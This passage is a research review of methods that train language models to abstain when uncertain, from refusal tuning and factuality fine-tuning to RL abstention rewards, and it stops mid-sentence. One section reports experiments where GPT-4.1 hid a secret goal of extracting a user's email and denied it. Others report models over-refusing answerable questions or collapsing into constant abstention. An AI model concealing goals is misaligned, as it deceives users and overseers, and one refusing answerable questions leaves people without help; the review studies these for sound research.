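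Huang and colleagues also tested SEAL as a way to refuse. If the model generates the rejection token, a program replaces the unfinished answer with a refusal. Asked who wrote the lyrics of "He Ain't Heavy, He's My Brother", the ordinary fine-tuned model answered Bob Dylan, while the SEAL model produced the rejection token in place of the name. Raising τ from 0.5 to 0.8 made the model refuse more unknown questions but answer fewer known ones correctly. SEAL did better than R-Tuning on both measures across that range. This is better evidence that SEAL improves how well the model separates known from unknown questions than a higher refusal rate alone would be.

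### Whether fixed labels must mislead

The stale-label argument assumes that old labels teach a model about its old abilities. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that this assumption can fail when a model learns to explain its own behaviour. They gave Qwen3-8B exam questions with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and trained it to say how its answer would change without the hint. The labels described the model's behaviour before training and stayed fixed, while a penalty kept its answers close to the original ones.

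The model's answers still drifted, and its explanations changed with them. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations and the model's explanation matched one of them, it matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. The same pattern appeared when models explained their moral verdicts on Reddit stories (82%) and their refusals of harmful or sensitive requests (63%). The model had apparently learned to report what it would currently do, even though its labels described something slightly different.

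Whether the explanations matched the model's old or current behaviour depended on how training was set up. Without the penalty on drift, they matched the old behaviour better. When Guo and colleagues controlled the labels directly, the explanations followed current behaviour if at least 70% of the labels agreed with it, but became unreliable at 60% or below. Higher learning rates also increased the drift and strengthened the effect. With LoRA, the effect appeared only when the added matrices had a rank (a measure of their size) of 96 or more. CRaFT's multiple-choice experiments and all of GRAIT's used rank 64.

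The study weakens the claim that fixed labels must make a model refuse according to its past knowledge. If a similar effect occurred in refusal tuning, a model could learn from slightly outdated labels to decline questions it cannot currently answer. But refusal tuning directly changes the behaviour its labels describe, because "I don't know" replaces the original answer, while an explanation leaves it in place. Refusal tuning also usually lacks the penalty that made the effect possible. And the refusals that Guo and colleagues studied were about safety rather than missing knowledge. To test the idea for knowledge, researchers would have to find questions that a model became able to answer after labelling and check whether it answers them.

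## Training on the model's own filtered answers

Several methods train a model on its own longer answers, such as biographies and explanations of diseases. They first delete doubtful claims or rank whole answers by how many of their claims seem true. The aim is a model that still answers but makes fewer false claims. Leaving a claim out of a long answer is like refusing to answer a question, so here too accuracy can rise just because the model says less.

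### From sampled answers to training text

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, set the pattern that most later methods follow.

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt, such as ten short biographies of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma.
2. Another language model splits each answer into atomic claims, which state one fact each ("Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris").
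3. A program scores every claim. It can look for support in an outside source such as Wikipedia, ask the model related questions and measure how consistent the answers are, or use the model's self-evaluation.
4. The developer either deletes the low-scoring claims and fine-tunes on the rest, or averages the scores for each answer and trains the model to prefer higher-scoring answers, usually with DPO.

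The average favours short answers. If three claims score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, their average is 0.9. Dropping the third raises the average to 0.95, although that claim was probably true.

For the consistency score, Tian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 turn each claim into a question, and drew 20 answers to it from Llama 1 7B. For a claim about Yo-Yo Ma's instrument, the question has to ask which instrument he plays, because "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could get "basketball" as well as "cello", which would look like uncertainty about the instrument. The score is the share of the 20 answers in the largest group of matching ones, whether or not that group agrees with the claim. If a biography calls Ma a flautist and all 20 answers say "cello", the false claim gets a perfect score. The method therefore rewards writing about subjects on which the model answers consistently, even when those answers contradict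 what was written.

### Three early versions

Tian and colleagues' training set covered 296 well-known people and 150 medical conditions. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) and *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) followed with their own versions. The table gives the average number of right and wrong claims per biography before and after training on answers ranked by factuality. The "before" figures are for Tian's models after ordinary fine-tuning, Lin's after standard instruction and preference training, and Zhang and Peng's base model with worked examples.

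| Study | Model | Source of the scores | Right claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Llama 1 7B | Wikipedia | 13.8 → 14.8 | 12.2 → 3.8 |
| | Llama 1 7B | Consistency | 13.8 → 10.6 | 12.2 → 2.9 |
| | Llama 2 7B | Wikipedia | 12.2 → 17.1 | 5.2 → 2.0 |
| | Llama 2 7B | Consistency | 12.2 → 11.3 | 5.2 → 2.1 |
| Lin and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | Retrieved documents | 24.6 → 25.9 | 35.0 → 28.5 |
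| Zhang, Peng and colleagues | Llama 1 7B | Trained self-evaluation | 7.7 → 8.5 | 16.9 → 13.5 |
| | Llama 2 7B | Trained self-evaluation | 8.8 → 12.1 | 12.7 → 14.4 |

Deleting claims at random would remove the same proportion of right and wrong ones, which none of these versions did. Llama 1 with consistency scores lost the most claims, but it dropped 23% of its right ones and 76% of its wrong ones. When answers were scored against Wikipedia, both of Tian's models made more right claims than before, so making fewer claims cannot explain the improvement.

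The best-known figures from Tian and colleagues are a 58% lower error rate on biographies and a 40% lower one on medical questions. These compare the Wikipedia version of Llama 2 with Meta's chat version, which made more correct claims per biography (19.0, against 17.1). Human raters who checked Llama 1's biographies against Wikipedia found that accuracy rose from 58% to 85%, so the model had not merely learned to score well on the automatic checker. Training with consistency scores helped Llama 1 much less on medical questions, raising accuracy from 63.0% to 64.2%. The tuned models also wrote simpler, less conversational sentences, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order.

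Lin and colleagues first tried training Llama 2 7B on biographies it had written with the help of retrieved documents. The documents raised the share of correct claims in the biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. But a model fine-tuned on these biographies scored only 35.7% when it wrote without documents, compared with 37.9% for one fine-tuned on the model's unaided biographies. Preference training widened the gap. The score fell to 23.5% when the document-assisted biographies were preferred over the unaided ones, and rose to 41.6% when the model's unaided answers were ranked against each other. This fits the earlier evidence that training a model on facts it does not know encourages fabrication, though the two kinds of biography may also have differed in style, and a model can learn such differences through DPO.

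For their main method, Lin and colleagues therefore sorted ordinary instructions into those that call for facts and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. They trained the model on its own samples for the factual instructions and on human answers for the rest. They then did preference training with separate pairs for helpfulness and factuality. The share of correct claims in biographies rose from 42.3% to 47.9%, and an automatic judge preferred the new model's answers to general instructions 51.2% of the time. When they used only the factuality pairs, starting from the standard fine-tuned model, the judge preferred the new answers 40.8% of the time, and biographies had 19.8 correct claims instead of 24.6. The helpfulness pairs evidently kept the answers from getting shorter. The model trained with the combined method still wrote less about obscure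 people, such as the actress Marianne McAndrew, while giving full accounts of famous ones. This is sensible if the claims it leaves out are the ones it would get wrong.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained models to judge their own claims, using graded answers to more than 80,000 questions, and then rated claims by self-evaluation with P(True). Without this training, the method raised Llama 1's score only from 30.7% to 31.3%, but with it the score reached 38.3%. Llama 2's score rose from 40.5% to 46.5%, mostly because it wrote more. Its biographies gained 3.3 correct claims and 1.8 wrong ones, so a smaller share of the text was false even though each biography contained more false claims.

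They also compared ways of choosing the preferred answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Choosing them with the trained judge raised the share of Llama 2's answers that were both true and informative from 39.0% to 53.4%. Preferring the largest group of answers with the same meaning raised it only to 42.3%, probably because the model often repeats the same misconception across samples on these questions.

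### Whose text, and whose filter

These studies changed several things at once. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) separates two of them, who wrote the training text and which criterion was used to filter its claims. The experiment used chat versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, and three kinds of text: biographies, plots of books and films, and explanations of medical terms.

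The training text came either from Wikipedia or from the model itself, which wrote ten samples per subject at temperature 0.7. Another model split the text into claims. The outside filter used a checking program, MiniCheck, and kept the claims that MiniCheck found were supported by the matching Wikipedia article. The inside filter used a probe on the model's hidden states and kept the claims that the probe predicted to be true. A further model then merged the remaining claims into a paragraph. If no claims remained for a subject, the training text was a refusal.

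The probe usually keeps fewer claims than the outside filter, so comparing the texts directly would have mixed the effect of truth with the effect of length. To prevent this, the researchers cut all versions of a text to the same number of claims, the smallest number left by any combination of source and filter. They kept the highest-scoring claims, or the first claims in the case of Wikipedia texts. For a control version, they picked the same number of the model's claims at random.

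The table shows the share of claims that Wikipedia supported when the models wrote about new subjects.

| Subject | Model | Untrained | Wikipedia text | Wikipedia text, probe | Own text, random | Own text, outside filter | Own text, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Mistral | 29.6% | 54.9% | 66.9% | 53.4% | 69.5% | 76.6% |
| | Gemma | 25.5% | 36.2% | 42.6% | 43.3% | 57.8% | 62.1% |
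| | Llama 2 | 31.6% | 32.9% | – | 42.2% | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| Plots | Mistral | 13.6% | 34.4% | 64.8% | 52.1% | 67.5% | 70.9% |
| | Gemma | 28.7% | 21.4% | 36.9% | 34.5% | 50.9% | 52.3% |
| | Llama 2 | 47.4% | 25.8% | 37.3% | 50.5% | 59.1% | 59.2% |
| Medical terms | Mistral | 34.6% | 56.8% | 64.1% | 41.1% | 60.9% | 68.8% |
| | Gemma | 43.6% | 44.1% | 54.8% | 47.9% | 54.6% | 60.7% |
| | Llama 2 | 33.2% | 48.9% | 54.7% | 41.2% | 57.9% | 65.1% |

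Training on the model's own text, filtered by the probe, gave the best result in all nine rows, although Llama 2's lead on plots is too small to be meaningful. It did so even though this training data was less accurate. Wikipedia supported only 64–86% of the claims in the model's own text that passed the probe, compared with all of the claims that passed the outside filter.

The source of the text had a less consistent effect than the filter. Randomly chosen claims from the model beat accurate Wikipedia text in six of the nine rows and lost in three. Part of Wikipedia's disadvantage may come from longer training. Each subject had ten model samples but only one Wikipedia text, so the researchers trained on the Wikipedia text for ten times as many steps. Gekhman and colleagues found that training on unknown facts does most of its harm when it continues for many steps.

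### What the models stopped saying

All the trained models wrote far less than the untrained ones. For Mistral's biographies, multiplying the published averages gives a rough count of supported and unsupported claims per request, assuming the accuracy figures leave out refusals, as they appear to.

| Version | Claims per answer | Refused | Supported claims per request | Unsupported claims per request |
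|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.1 | 1.2% | 18.5 | 43.9 |
| Wikipedia text | 10.1 | 26.9% | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Wikipedia text, probe | 10.6 | 32.2% | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Own text, random | 12.5 | 28.5% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Own text, outside filter | 11.2 | 27.6% | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Own text, probe | 10.5 | 29.3% | 5.7 | 1.7 |

Compared with the untrained model, the best version made about 69% fewer supported claims and 96% fewer unsupported ones. It clearly removed unsupported claims at a higher rate, but a user who wanted a full biography would also have lost most of the supported ones. Much of that loss comes from the cut to equal length, which was necessary for the experiment but which a developer could skip.

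The comparison between the two filters is more encouraging. Mistral made about as many supported claims with the probe as with the outside filter, and roughly 30% fewer unsupported ones. On medical terms, the probe also raised Llama 2's refusals from 8.3% to 17.5%. By the same calculation, Llama 2 made 7% fewer supported claims and 31% fewer unsupported ones, so more frequent refusal does not explain the whole gain there either.

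The random control still carried some information about what the model knew, because the filters had set the length of each text, so obscure subjects got short texts or refusals. Training on it raised Mistral's accuracy on biographies from 29.6% to 53.4%, a gain that may not come only from giving shorter answers. On plots, Mistral learned from it to refuse 66.5% of requests. The difference between the random and filtered versions therefore understates what filtering contributes.

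Answers can also say less because each claim is vaguer, which counting claims doesn't measure. The claims that only the probe accepted were shorter than those that only the outside filter accepted, averaging 5.8 words against 7.0 in Mistral's biographies. For the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, only the probe accepted the claim that he "published books", while only the outside filter accepted the claim that he became a professor at the University of Halle.

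Training made the model's biographies vaguer. Two people rated the detail in 100 biographies by the trained Mistral from 0 to 2, ignoring accuracy. The average was 0.95, or 1.15 without the 17 refusals, while the untrained model's biographies were always quite detailed. A trained-model biography that read "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work" scored 0 for detail but counts as fully accurate. The raters did not score the version trained with the outside filter, so we can't tell how much of the probe's advantage comes from vagueness.

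On short trivia questions, where answers have little room to be vague, the outside filter did slightly better than the probe, with 72.9% against 71.0% for Mistral and 65.8% against 64.8% for Llama 2. This fits the suspicion that some of the probe's advantage on other tests comes from vague answers. But the differences are small, and Mistral's is well within the variation between training runs. Llama 2 also refused more than half of the questions. With the outside filter, it answered about 30% of all questions correctly, compared with about 28% if it had refused the same number at random.

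### Why less accurate text can train a more accurate model

The most likely explanation is that the outside filter keeps lucky guesses. Suppose a model does not know the birth years of 1,000 obscure people, and each guess has a 5% chance of being right. If it writes ten biographies of each person, about 500 of its 10,000 guesses will be correct. The outside filter deletes the wrong years and keeps the correct ones, so the model trains on stating birth years it does not know. A probe that detects uncertainty would delete most of these lucky guesses.

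If a false claim passes the probe, the model would probably have made it anyway, so training on it repeats an existing error but does not teach the model to guess. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* offers some support for this account. The probe's advantage over the outside filter was generally largest for subjects that appear rarely in a large public collection of web text, where lucky guesses should be most common. For medical terms, the advantage varied less with rarity.

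Checking errors may also contribute. MiniCheck agreed with human labels on 83% of claims in a separate test, and Wikipedia articles leave out many true facts, so some of the "unsupported" claims that passed the probe were true.

The probe learned from MiniCheck's verdicts on other subjects, so although the paper describes it as reading the model's beliefs, it may also have learned which kinds of claim Wikipedia usually supports, such as short and general ones. Training the probe still requires an outside source, though only for a few hundred subjects. Probes can also fail outright, as the one for Llama 2 did when it rejected every claim in the Wikipedia biographies, leaving that cell in the table empty.

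Repeating the method could also entrench misconceptions, because one that the model holds firmly will pass the probe and return as training text. The experiment covers a single round and did not measure this. If a model knows less about some groups of people, it may learn to refuse requests about them more often. The rewriting step also adds errors. In texts built only from supported claims, 6–7% of the claims no longer had support after splitting and merging.

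### Correcting parts of an answer

Ranking whole answers gives a crude signal, because the better answer usually contains some false sentences and the worse one some true ones. Ordinary DPO makes all the sentences in the preferred answer more likely. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels every sentence and trains only on the correct sentences in the preferred answer and the incorrect ones in the rejected answer. If the preferred biography has nine true sentences and one false one, training no longer reinforces the false one.

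A model can also be trained to show the reader where its knowledge ends. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) deletes wrong fragments from the model's own responses before training on them. In mathematics, where later steps depend on earlier ones, it replaces the first wrong step and everything after it with "Unsure from here". A version of Llama 3 70B trained this way was 87% accurate across four subjects, compared with 51% after standard fine-tuning, but its responses were only 51% complete. A variant keeps the doubtful fragments and marks them as "Unsure", so the reader can decide whether to trust them.

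*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) asks a model to revise its own answer by deleting each claim below a chosen confidence level or replacing it with a less specific claim that the model is confident about. A model unsure whether someone was born in 1912 or 1914 could write "in the 1910s". The vaguer claim keeps useful information that deletion would lose, though a score that counts claims would treat it as equal to the specific one.

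In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) train a model to assign a confidence to each claim as it reasons, so that it can leave doubtful claims out of its answer. They report up to 39.9% better claim accuracy on biographies with no loss in factual recall, which would fall if the model only said less. Their method also uses reinforcement learning, where the reward has to keep the model from gaining accuracy just by saying less. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that optimising for accuracy alone tends to shorten answers, and that rewarding detail as well can produce accurate but irrelevant facts.

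### Training a model to admit its errors

Filtering removes a model's errors from the training text, but a model can also train on wrong answers followed by an admission that they were wrong. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) did this in *Spilling the Beans*, using GPT-4.1 and 385 school-level questions. Each question appeared twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model trained on both the answer and an honest reply.

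The researchers tested whether this honesty would spread to more serious deception. In some runs, they gave the model a secret goal, such as getting a user's email address while acting as a tutor, and told it not to reveal the goal. When asked directly, the untrained model always denied having one. After training, the model's answers almost perfectly distinguished runs with a secret goal from runs without one, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.98 out of 1.

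Training on the false answers was essential. When Li and colleagues supplied them only as context and trained the model only on the admissions, it no longer revealed any details of its secret goals. But a model that trains on false answers may also start giving them to users. In spring 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid this by using errors that GPT-4.1 already made. They sampled ten answers to each question in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and kept the questions that the model got right 40–80% of the time. One training set used wrong answers that the model had never given, and another used its own wrong answers to the same questions.

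They then tested the models on SimpleQA questions that the original GPT-4.1 had answered correctly.

| Training | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Own errors | 11% |
| Planted errors | 48% |
| Original recipe of Li and colleagues | 43% |

The untrained model's 9% presumably reflects variation between samples. Training on planted errors taught the model to answer falsely about half the time, in line with its training examples, half of which gave false answers. Training the model on its own errors changed little. This supports the explanation that the probe's imperfect text worked because training a model on false statements it already produces does little harm.

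On honesty, however, the model trained on planted errors did better than the one trained on its own errors. Chaurasia and colleagues gave the models right and wrong answers to defend, told them to conceal any mistake, and then asked whether the answer was true. The model trained on planted errors admitted that wrong answers were wrong 48 percentage points more often than it called right answers wrong. For the model trained on its own errors, the difference was 5 points, no better than without training. The model trained on planted errors was also far better at revealing secret goals.

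The researchers tested two explanations, and neither held up. The first was that the model failed to learn honesty because it believed its own errors. If so, training on errors it made only occasionally should have worked better than training on its most persistent ones, but the results were nearly identical. The second was that the model had only learned to disown its own answers, but both versions also rejected wrong answers from other sources 89% of the time. Li and colleagues had suggested another possibility, that training a model to give answers it can tell are false makes it less truthful, and training it to admit the falsehoods then corrects this. Honest mistakes would leave less dishonesty to correct. All of these results come from one model, mostly with a single random seed.

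The planted version is unsuitable for reducing fabrication, though developers could keep it as a separate copy for questioning another model about its behaviour. The version trained on its own errors is safer to deploy. When shown its own wrong answers, it rejected 47% of them, compared with 27% for the planted version. Chaurasia and colleagues do not report how often it rejected its own right answers, so it may have become better at spotting its errors or just more willing to say it was wrong.

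## Reinforcement learning that rewards saying "I don't know"

Refusal tuning and filtered training text both require developers to choose the desired response before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the developer sets only a score for each kind of outcome, and the model learns from its own attempts. Whether it learns to abstain depends first on the scores for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know".

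### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs c, and abstaining earns r. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)c on average. This is more than r when

p > (r + c) / (1 + c)

With c = 1 and r = 0 the threshold is 50%, and with c = 3 and r = 0 it is 75%. If the model would get a question right 60% of the time, answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average in the first setting, so the model should answer. In the second, answering earns 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. Only the relative spacing of the scores matters, so scores of 1, 0.75 and 0 for a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer give the same 75% threshold as 1, 0 and −3.

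Under plain right-or-wrong grading, c and r are both zero. The threshold is then also zero, so guessing raises the expected reward whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

The scores also reward a model for better distinguishing the questions it can answer from those it can't. In the earlier example, a model got 600 of 1,000 questions right. With c = 3, always answering scores 600 − 1,200 = −600 and always abstaining scores 0. The version that refused selectively, with 540 right and 60 wrong, scores 360. If a model can't tell which questions it is more likely to get right, its best strategy is to answer everything or nothing, depending on whether its average accuracy is above the threshold. This strategy is much simpler to learn, and models repeatedly adopt it in the experiments.

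### Tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that right-or-wrong grading is a main reason fabrication survives the later stages of training. They prove that pretraining produces errors even when the training text contains none. If a fifth of arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, appear exactly once in that text, we should expect a base model to fabricate answers about at least a fifth of such facts. Later training could correct this, but developers compete on benchmarks that discourage abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a fabrication.

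"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that test instructions state a confidence target t, a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, and a score of 0 for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, answering then beats abstaining on average only when the model's chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper mistakenly prints 2) and 9 for 90%. Because the instructions give the model the target, a single model can get the best score at every target, and a tester can check whether it abstains more as the target rises.

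The argument shows what right-or-wrong grading rewards, but not how much fabrication it causes. A benchmark affects a model only through its developers' choices. But reinforcement learning for reasoning commonly uses the same kind of score as its reward, so the incentive acts directly on the model.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) compared DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, two models fine-tuned to reason, with the instruction-tuned models they were built on. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining, even in mathematics and science, where their answers were more accurate. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention did not improve on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. A system prompt describing when not to answer helped both kinds of model. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models fail to abstain even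 when their internal states indicate that a problem has no solution.

### Questions that nobody can answer

Those two studies concern questions that have no answer, not gaps in one model's memory. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a problem that defines x but not y, then asks for x² + y. No model could answer it, so "I don't know" is the right label for every model and stays right throughout training. But one model may be able to name an obscure composer's teacher when another can't, and a model that can't at the start of training may be able to by the end.

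Their reward trains a model to spot defective questions, but also to guess at answerable ones it finds hard. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3, or 1 if the model also identifies what is missing. On an answerable one, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. In the formula, c = 0 and r = −1 give a threshold of −1, so on any question the model recognises as answerable, even a guess with no chance of being right earns more than "I don't know".

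A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way, after supervised fine-tuning on similar examples, refused 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%. It refused 20.4% of answerable ones, up from 18.8%, so it had learned to tell the two kinds of question apart. Its accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, but the same training without unanswerable questions gave 67.5%.

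Removing the penalty for refusing answerable questions raised the refusal rate to 82.4% on unanswerable questions and 36.2% on answerable ones. By the earlier calculation with two bell curves, the two kinds of question are 1.3 standard deviations apart with or without the penalty, so the penalty made the model refuse less often without changing how well it told them apart.

### How the score reaches the model

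Most of the experiments since 2025 use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each training question, the current model writes a group of responses. A program scores each response, subtracts the group's average score, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

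The table shows two groups of eight, with scores of 1 for right, −1 for wrong and 0 for abstaining.

| Group | Average score | Advantage of a right answer | Of a wrong answer | Of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | −0.75 | – | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 5 right, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions | 0.50 | +0.71 | −2.12 | −0.71 |

Training makes "I don't know" more likely on the first question and less likely on the second, although nobody labelled either as known or unknown. With these scores, abstaining becomes more likely whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, which is the 50% threshold applied to a small sample. Refusal-aware tuning estimates what the model knows by sampling answers to each question before training, then keeps using that estimate. Reinforcement learning samples from the current model at every step, so its estimate stays up to date.

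The method can reinforce abstention only if some response in the group abstains. And if all eight responses get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

### From preference pairs to a three-way score

In an early version, *Rejection Improves Reliability*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used a reward model instead. They sampled Llama 2 7B chat several times per question and built preference pairs from the results, much as Cheng and colleagues did for their preference training. They ranked a right answer above a refusal when every sample was right, a right answer above a wrong one when only some were right, and a refusal above a wrong answer when none was right. For questions without reference answers, they ranked answering above refusing when more than half of the samples agreed. They trained a reward model on these pairs, then used it to train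 the chat model with PPO.

On arithmetic problems, right answers fell only from 36.1% to 31.9%, while wrong ones fell from 59.4% to 11.9%. Answering the same number of problems at random would have left 16.6% right, so the model had become much better at choosing which problems to answer. Arithmetic makes that choice easy, though, because the size of the numbers shows how hard a problem is. On school mathematics, for which the researchers used no reference answers, right answers fell from 24.6% to 17.0%, not far above the 14.4% expected from refusing at random.

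Xu and colleagues also tried a baseline that directly scored right answers 1, refusals 0 and wrong answers −1. With it, the model got 27.6% of arithmetic questions right and 32.4% wrong, and did worse than random refusal on school mathematics.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, returned to those three scores with GRPO and much better results. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, the question set also used to test *ConfQA*, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. These are the results for Llama without retrieved documents:

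| Version | CRAG: right | Wrong | Natural Questions: right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 40.1% | 44.5% | 43.9% | 49.2% |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 30.8% | 69.2% |
| R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 25.9% | 42.5% |
| Method of Xu and colleagues | 32.2% | 32.8% | 33.2% | 37.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| TruthRL | 38.7% | 16.3% | 43.8% | 30.9% |

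The version trained with a right-or-wrong reward is a useful baseline because it had similar training and never abstained on these questions. If it had abstained at random as often as TruthRL did, it would have answered 23.5% of questions correctly on CRAG and 35.4% on Natural Questions. TruthRL answered 38.7% and 43.8% correctly. A shifted cut-off for abstaining cannot explain that difference. TruthRL's share of correct answers was about four points lower than the baseline's actual share on each test.

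Qwen lost more of its right answers, about a third. Averaged over the four tests, it got 18.6% right and 12.9% wrong with TruthRL, compared with 28.6% right and 70.6% wrong with the right-or-wrong reward. If it had abstained as often but at random, it would have got only about 10% right.

In the paper's best-known result, Llama's wrong answers on CRAG with retrieved documents fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. Its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, so the model had probably also become better at using the documents.

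### Fixed labels add little

Wei and colleagues tested whether labels made in advance would help. They sampled 256 answers per training question and marked a question as unknown if none was right. On those questions, abstaining earned +1 and any other response earned −1. The net score (right minus wrong), averaged over the four tests, fell slightly from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the labels becoming outdated, the problem that CRaFT was designed to fix.

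The arithmetic of GRPO supports them. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages whether abstaining scores 0 or +1. Marking a question as unknown therefore matters only when the model answers it correctly, and then it penalises the right answer.

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, a paper from the ACL conference's 2026 *Findings*, rely on labels fixed in advance throughout. They drew six samples per question at temperature 0.2 and computed the correctness rate and the semantic entropy. The model "has knowledge" if at least one sample is right, and is "honest" if the entropy is zero. Each question gets one of the four combinations, which the prompt then gives to the model in words. The reward is 1 for a right answer plus a value for the combination:

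| | Entropy zero | Entropy above zero |
|---|---|---|
| At least one sample right | +2 | +1 |
| No sample right | −1 | −2 |

The second term depends only on the question, so it adds the same amount to every response to that question. By itself, it does not reward "I don't know" more than a guess. It also ranks a misconception repeated six times above six different wrong answers.

Most of the benefit came before reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning with the verbal labels, Llama 3 8B averaged 72.3% on the paper's precision measure, the share of known questions it answered correctly. PPO raised this to 73.8%, and a separate model that used retrieved passages to correct answers raised it to 74.3%. Dong and colleagues' main results do not include the refusal rates needed for a comparison with random refusal. The gains are therefore evidence that the model expresses more of what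 it knows, but they do not show that it abstains more selectively.

### Choosing the reward for abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied r while keeping the other scores at 1 and −1, a scheme from Godin and colleagues (2019). They trained Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B on medical exam questions with four options and an added "I don't know". The table shows their results alongside the threshold from the formula, which is (r + 1)/2 here.

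| r | Threshold | Granite: right | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

At r = −0.5, the threshold is 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options. Abstaining therefore never earns more reward, on average, than a blind guess, and neither model abstained.

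Granite went from almost always answering to never answering as the threshold passed its average accuracy of about 47%. A model that could not tell which questions it would get right would behave in much the same way. Granite could tell to some extent, since at r = 0 it answered 15% of questions correctly, compared with about 10% under random abstention. Qwen changed more gradually. At r = 0.3 it got 48% right, compared with 39% under random abstention, but it had started at 67.5%. At r = 0 it did no better than random abstention, and the untrained model, when offered "I don't know" as an option, got 65.4% right with about the same number of errors. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

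On open-ended mathematics, Granite almost never abstained before training, so the reward had nothing to reinforce. It ended with 66% right and no abstentions. To get it to abstain, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After training with r = −0.5, it then got 35% right and 26% wrong. The 66% version would have got more right, about 40%, if it had abstained at random equally often. Fine-tuning first on labels based on the model's own failures, as in R-Tuning, gave even worse results, with 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong. The researchers suspect that this version began with too many refusals, about 60% after fine-tuning on the medical questions.

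Wei and colleagues ran a similar sweep for Llama on CRAG with retrieved documents.

| r | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% removed 6.1 points of right answers and 3.6 of wrong ones, so 63% of the answers lost were right, which is within the range the formula predicts. When the threshold rose from 25% to 50%, only 13% of the answers lost were right. Wei and colleagues recommend r = 0 because it had the highest net score, but the net score weights outcomes exactly as that reward does, so a user who minds errors more should prefer another setting.

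### Collapse into constant abstention

Granite is not the only model to reach 100% abstention. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, scoring correct answers 1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1. With batches of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. In a group containing only wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining always has a positive advantage, and early in training these groups outnumbered the others that affect abstention. Once every response abstains, all the advantages are zero and the model cannot recover. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

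Always abstaining earns the model more reward than always answering, because with a prompt alone it gave more wrong answers than right ones. Answering selectively would earn more than either, but a model that has stopped answering can no longer learn to do this.

KARL changes both the reward and the training schedule. If any response in the group is right, right answers score 1, and abstentions and errors score −1. If none is right, abstentions score 1 and errors score −1. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use this reward and the other half use a plain right-or-wrong reward, under which groups containing only errors and abstentions have no effect on training. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward. When the first stage used only the right-or-wrong reward, the model lost the habit of abstaining and never regained it. When the first stage used only the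 new reward, right answers fell to 36.0%.

The results on new questions from Natural Questions were:

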